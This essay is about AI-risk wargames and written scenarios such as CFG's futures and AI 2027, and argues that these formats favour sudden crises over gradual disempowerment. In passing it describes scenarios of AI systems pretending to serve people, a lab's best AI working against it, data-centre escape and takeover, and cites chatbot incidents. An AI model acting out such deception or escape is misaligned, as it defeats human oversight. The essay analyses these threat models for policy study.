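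Other designers are uneasy about letting AI act as referee. *Rehearsing the Future* presents a free single-player game about election misinformation in which an AI tells the story, plays the other characters and decides what the player's actions cause. Its makers ask whether it is responsible to let AI do the scoring, and suggest combining digital tools with in-person exercises. The worry is greater in a game about people losing control to AI, because the referee would be an AI judging what AI systems do. If the referee assumes that welfare payments will keep everyone content, players may be less inclined to argue with an AI's confident text than with a human facilitator.

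### Written scenarios

A writer can follow slow change without game mechanics. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did so in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, a project it completed in 2025. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings, in steps of several months to two years.

The "Big AI" scenario covers much of what tabletop exercises miss. In 2026, people let AI agents manage their groceries and calendars, and switching providers becomes harder as the agents become integrated into other services. By late 2027, in one of the two endings, AI systems run compliance, personnel and product strategy inside the largest AI companies. By 2028, office workers everywhere depend on those companies' tools because they have no workable alternative, and students are turning away from computer science. These changes happen without any meeting or vote,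 and a facilitator would need five turns to cover them.

But that version ends in a confrontation, in which the companies hint that they will leave Europe, the European Commission refuses to give in, and the companies begin to suspend their services. The other ending, "The agent economy", is quieter and leaves users with European and open alternatives. CFG reserves the title "Loss of control" for an ending to its fastest scenario, in which AI systems only pretend to serve people. Even without players to entertain, the writers tended to connect serious loss of control with a confrontation or a hidden enemy.

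CFG's method may explain some of this. CFG began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, such as where to direct billions in investment, and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses because they depend mostly on what AI can do, and public backlash because it works mainly through other factors. Each of the nine either happens or doesn't, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and the team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. A process that is always partly under way doesn't fit naturally into such a list. The team brought job losses and public anger back when it wrote the stories, but neither determined which stories it wrote. CFG also says it deliberately avoided covering day-to-day disruption extensively.

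CFG gives no probabilities. Like the wargames, its scenarios are meant to help people prepare, and the number of endings of each kind doesn't reflect how likely that kind is.

Writing a scenario can also test a policy. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes that anyone with a plan for advanced AI try to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. The project thinks many plans would fail this test. In the comments, the project adds that a plan loses credibility if it depends on a major actor behaving very differently from what its incentives suggest, with no argument for why it would.

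Testing a policy against a short written scenario works well for slow problems. For example, a government might adopt a trigger point like those from the Washington workshop, promising to expand unemployment insurance once underemployment reaches 12%. In the Windfall Trust's scenario, underemployment rises from 8% to 14%, so the policy starts on time. But if the scenario is a decade in which people keep their jobs and hours but approve whatever the software recommends, underemployment stays at 8% and the policy never starts. Ten minutes of writing is enough to find this flaw, which a four-hour game might never reach.

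One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that every concrete scenario implicitly settles who may decide, who can overrule them and who obeys without being forced. Games do this too, but their players can refuse to go along. CFG's writers decided by themselves that the Commission would be defiant, the companies would make their threat and the public would be patient. If people had played those roles, one company might have broken with the others to take the whole European market.

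Outside critics can make up for some of this. CFG first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. Its 20 or so expert reviewers suggested that rival powers might settle into a long, tense standoff instead, so CFG wrote both endings. Armstrong's experiments suggest that imagining an opponent works poorly compared with facing one. But his cases were mostly short disputes between two parties, and opponents may matter less in the years when thousands of firms are each automating one more task. A writer could cover those years, then bring in players for the day the companies threaten to leave.

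## Whether the games distort the picture of AI risk

A written scenario can pass a game's assumptions on to people who have never played one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI assistants in 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. The AI Futures Project says that wargames informed the scenario, so if AI games lean towards sudden crises, they may have tilted the forecast as well.

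### What *AI 2027* took from games

The AI Futures Project lists wargames as one of five influences on the scenario, along with trend extrapolation, expert feedback, experience of working at OpenAI, and earlier forecasts that turned out well. It reports about 25 exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. On its About page, it also says the exercises have helped its thinking about how AGI might go.

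The AI Futures Project makes only one specific claim about what a game adds. In a footnote to its post on testing policies against scenarios, it says its exercise produces stories that are "roughly in equilibrium", meaning that each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Someone writing alone can easily forget that a country that has signed a treaty may be looking for a way out of it, but someone playing that country will probably remember.

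A reader objected that real leaders sometimes act from ego or on a whim. For slow change, the roles missing from the game matter more. Nobody plays the purchasing managers and voters in Kulveit and Douglas's account, so a story can be in equilibrium among a dozen players and still leave out the pressures on everyone else.

None of these statements names an event in *AI 2027* that came from a game, and other accounts by the same people credit other sources. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text, lists what changed his mind while he worked on it. He credits the project's research supplements and doesn't mention the exercises. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) explains why he moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He lists no games among his reasons, which include newly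 tested models, faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and how impressive he found one of the models.

Those documents mostly concern when powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will improve. Benchmark results are little help in predicting what a president would do. The project considers its forecast much less well grounded after the end of 2026, and its exercise begins in April 2027, so the games cover the period with the least data. The scenario also splits into two endings at a moment that would suit a game, when OpenBrain has evidence that its best AI is working against it and must decide whether to slow down. It is reasonable to suspect that the games had some influence here, but the published record doesn't establish it.

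The speed of the story in AI 2027 has a documented explanation that doesn't involve games. Alexander describes two possible brakes on AI: a shortage of computing power could slow AI research, and factories and regulations could slow the automation of everything else. If both brakes held, AI would transform the economy gradually over decades. AI 2027 rejects the first, on the grounds that AI researchers would find ways to use computing power more efficiently. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives about a year later, in a world that has otherwise barely changed.

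The AI Futures Project has also considered slow social forces and set them aside for the same reason. Its reply to critics of *AI 2027* discusses Anton Leicht's argument that AI progress will slow as start-ups become ordinary corporate suppliers, customers use up the computing power and the public turns hostile. The group agrees that these effects are real and important, but expects the decisive research to happen behind closed doors within about a year, before most of society has adopted the technology.

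The scenario includes some gradual processes, but speeds them up. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to *AI 2027*, people are at first reluctant to let AI agents buy things without permission, but a few years later most are comfortable with it. By late 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, although unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. People who refuse advice from the newest AI lose out to rivals who accept it, which resembles Kulveit and Douglas's argument about competition. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider an AI's escape from its data centre possible, but not the most likely route to a takeover. If they had simply copied the most dramatic moments from a game, they would probably have chosen the escape.

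Games contributed something to *AI 2027*, but nobody has shown that they caused its sudden ending. Its argument about AI research would lead to that ending even without the games.

Scenarios also shape the games. The AI Futures exercise starts from the scenario's version of April 2027, so later runs can't independently confirm the story up to that point. Shamir and colleagues built their European exercises on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, so the threat model came first and the game helped officials think about it. *Intelligence Rising* is a clearer case of a game changing beliefs, because its facilitators say that running it made them much more worried about war.

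News coverage can give a scenario more authority than its creators claimed for it. In *The Day After 2*, cyber policy writer Sean Lawson (2026) discusses the Axios report on AI companies' rehearsals for a catastrophe that the companies expect within six to twelve months. He complains that journalists treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat, reasoning that serious people must have grounds for their worry. Those people may well have grounds, but the rehearsal itself is not evidence of the threat.

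### What a sudden ending is worth

Suppose someone gives even odds to two possibilities: that the main danger from AI is sudden, and that it is gradual. Suppose also that a game ends in a sudden crisis 90% of the time if the real danger is sudden, and 80% of the time if it is gradual. These invented figures allow designers and players some insight into which danger is real, while assuming that the format produces crises either way. After one game that ends in a crisis, the probability that the danger is sudden is

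$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 53\%$$

The ending is what this person should have expected in both cases, so it moves them by only three points.

Now suppose that 43 games, as many as in the *Intelligence Rising* record, all end in a crisis. (The real ones did not all end the same way.) If each game were independent evidence, the odds would be multiplied by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 each time:

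$$1.125^{43} \approx 158$$

Odds of 158 to 1 are a probability of more than 99%. Someone who began undecided would end up almost certain, based on a format that produces crises 80% of the time even when the danger is gradual.

The mistake is to treat the games as independent. All 43 shared rules and facilitators. If the rules happen to reward theft and races, they do so in every session. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for respondents who resemble one another, which replaces the number of responses *n* with a smaller effective number:

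$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between responses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Applied to 43 sudden endings, it gives:

| Correlation between games | Effective number of games | Probability that the danger is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | over 99% |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 56% |
| 1 | 1 | 53% |

Nobody has measured how strongly the results of AI games are correlated. Even a weak correlation would remove most of the apparent certainty, and with a strong one, 43 games would provide about as much evidence as two independent games.

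A scripted result is no evidence of which danger is real. RAND scripted all four runs of Robot Insurgency to reveal that AI agents were behind the attack, so the probability of that revelation was 100% whichever danger is real.

Under the same invented figures, an unusual ending is stronger evidence than a common one. A game ends quietly 10% of the time if the danger is sudden and 20% if it is gradual, so one quiet ending raises the probability of a gradual danger from 50% to 67%. It would take about six sudden endings to bring that probability back to 50%. For someone who accepts these figures, the run in which AI advisers gained control through persuasion deserves more attention than another run in which a model is stolen, even though the advisers took months rather than decades.

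The calculation treats a game as a measuring instrument, but unlike a thermometer, a game has no contact with the thing it measures. A session held in 2026 can reflect the 2030s only through what its designers and players already know or guess. If they have no insight into which danger is real, the two probabilities are equal and running more games will not help.

Players can still learn from the reasoning in a game. They may notice a consequence they had missed, such as that an obedient AI could influence the people who write its instructions. One run is enough for this, because anyone can check the reasoning after the game, and repeating the game wouldn't make it any sounder.

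Players may find it hard to separate the argument about AI risk from the experience of playing. The AI Futures Project warns that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, and that a detailed scenario can make its own writer overconfident. Spending four hours dealing with an AI takeover in a game presumably has a similar effect. The group's remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting points, which could also work for games.

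A single storyline also tends to leave out interruptions. A writer called Yitzi answered *AI 2027* with a version in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the rapid phase of AI progress into the 2030s. The project replied that each shock might have, say, a 30% chance, so none belongs in a story made of the likeliest events. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be

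$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

The most likely single story contains no shocks, even though at least one shock is more likely than not to occur. A game with dice can represent this better, because a facilitator can roll for each shock every turn.

Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He will receive $100 if he is right and pay $800 if he is wrong, with a deadline of April 2028. The bet concerns the accuracy of *AI 2027* as a whole, so neither result would show that the danger is gradual.

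### Slow changes that researchers have measured

Observations of real people and companies are better evidence about both dangers. For slow change, the largest study so far covers personal use of AI. *Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models searched them for the risk that the AI would distort a person's picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over actions that ought to express their own values. In one common pattern, a person asks what to text a partner, sends the AI's message unchanged and comes back for the next one.

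Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The study also covers more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They increased even within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI's behaviour had changed, whether people had grown more willing to confide in it, or whether more vulnerable people had started leaving ratings.

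The ratings fit the gradual account best. People rated the risky conversations above average, as one would expect if each step towards dependence feels like good service. The exceptions were conversations in which people had acted against their own values, often with regret, and these scored well below average.

The study is at most suggestive evidence of gradual disempowerment. The theory is about effects that build up over time, but the study looks at one conversation at a time and can't follow a person from month to month. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they acknowledge that the scenario in that paper could happen with or without this kind of personal dependence. For example, an official at the benefits office could stop reading the drafts even if she never asks an AI about her marriage and sees the world accurately.

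Revenue figures are more direct evidence about the economic part of the theory. Kokotajlo notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for handing programming tasks to AI, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Customers who pay that much presumably use it for a good deal of real work.

But revenue doesn't show who makes the decisions. A programmer who reads every line the tool writes may pay the same as one who has stopped reading. Programming is also easier to check than most work, because people can run the program and see whether it does what they wanted, while a benefits office has no such test for a ruling.

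American public opinion seems fairly hostile to AI. In 2025 the AI Futures Project put OpenAI's approval rating at −24 and expected it to fall further as people lost jobs. The September 2026 polling that Wilkins cites found majority support for an immediate pause.

These polls count against the version of the slow story in which people contentedly go along with the changes, and they support Jedlička, who expects resistance. But people can worry about something without making it a priority. The AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, and noted that climate change had just scored 1% on the same question.

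Studies of writing offer some evidence about how AI could affect culture. *Who's in Charge?* reviews a study by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), which found that people who wrote with an opinionated language model expressed different opinions from people who wrote without it. Two other groups found in 2024 that AI assistance can make people's work more alike.

These results don't establish cultural drift, because people can change what they write without changing what they value. Drift also doesn't require an AI that favors particular views. It could come from millions of people gradually finding it normal to ask a machine first.

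All this evidence concerns components of a gradual loss of control, but none of it measures what share of decisions people still make or whether they could take back decisions they have handed over.

### Failures that people notice

Sudden failures are easier to document. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically, and in 2024, Google's Gemini told a user to die. Kokotajlo and Lifland find these incidents interesting because the users don't seem to have encouraged the AIs to say such things.

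The incidents support one of the assumptions behind *AI 2027*, that a developer can train a model to behave well without being able to check whether the training worked. But an alarming message is very different from an abrupt loss of control, because the company can still correct or withdraw the model.

Sudden AI failures are easier to record than gradual disempowerment, so comparing the number of known cases of each would be misleading. A sudden failure has a date, a witness and usually a transcript. If ten thousand offices stopped reading their software's drafts this year, there would be no single event to report. Lists of incidents therefore overrepresent sudden events, for much the same reason that games do. A long list shows that sudden failures happen, but not that they are the greater danger.

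### Whether to prepare for crises

If governments act mainly after shocks, players in a crisis exercise rehearse the moment when governments are most likely to make policy. RAND chose emergencies for roughly this reason, and AI companies seem to expect something similar. According to the Axios report that Lawson discusses, the companies' planning for a major attack includes "racing to educate members of Congress".

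Lawson is sceptical of this view of politics. He says American cybersecurity debates have followed the same script for thirty years: catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario prompts it to act sooner. He calls the script a failure. His criticism is a useful warning against waiting for a disaster to persuade governments, although it doesn't show that they ignore disasters that have happened.

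A slow problem may also reach governments as a series of emergencies. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) describes this pattern, defining a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that builds up over time and across places. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities only partly deal with it. Antibiotic resistance, for example, grows with each unnecessary prescription, and occasionally an outbreak that doctors can't treat puts it briefly in the news.

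On this view, a game about a sudden event could be a fair way to study a slow process. Suppose the benefits office's software wrongly stops payments to 40,000 people. Ministers would face a crisis lasting days, and while handling it they would discover that nobody on the staff can write a ruling any more. The European officials made a similar discovery when they had to act against an AI developer their own government had funded. Designers could choose crises for the slow processes they would expose.

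The idea of a creeping crisis fits Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms very well, since attacks and lies are the kind of smaller events that foreshadow something worse. It fits Kulveit and Douglas's account less well. People would protest if payments stopped, but in that account the software mostly works. A creeping crisis also threatens widely shared values, and cultural drift could change those values before anyone felt threatened. If people came to find it odd for a human to decide a benefits claim, they would not see the loss of human decision-makers as a crisis.

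Even when a crisis exposes the slow process, it may come late. In the invented country where AI's share of decisions starts at 10%, a government might act in year two, when the share is 27%, or wait for a scandal in year six, when it is 80%. It might then pass a law strong enough to make the share fall as fast as it had grown.

| When the government acts | AI's share at that point | Decisions to return to people, per 100 | Years needed to get back to 10% |
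|---|---|---|---|
| Year two | 27% | 17 | 2 |
| Year six | 80% | 70 | 6 |

A government that waits four years has to find staff for about four times as many decisions. The table understates how much harder the late government's task is, because it ignores lock-in and assumes that reversal is equally fast in both cases.

Acting early also has drawbacks, which the table omits. In year two the government would be giving up cheap and popular services to prevent a harm that hasn't appeared, with only revenue figures and samples of conversations as evidence. It might hold back harmless changes, or make people sign files that software handles more fairly. Governments that respond to every worrying trend will waste a lot of effort. A smaller step would be to count delegated decisions and retain some staff who can still do the work, which would also be useful in a crisis.

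The two dangers can also compete for the same remedy. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan for avoiding disaster as a recommendation, not a prediction. The AI Futures Project again lists tabletop exercises among the work's influences. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

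If the plan worked, it would greatly reduce the danger of a sudden takeover in the 2030s, but it would also give firms and ministries ten more years to hand work to already very capable AI, with dozens of suppliers competing to provide it. Davidson would see this as time to notice and correct problems, while Kulveit and Douglas would see nearly ideal conditions for the decline they describe. Inspectors enforcing the delay would look for covert AI projects, which would not tell them whether anyone at the benefits office was reading the AI's drafts.
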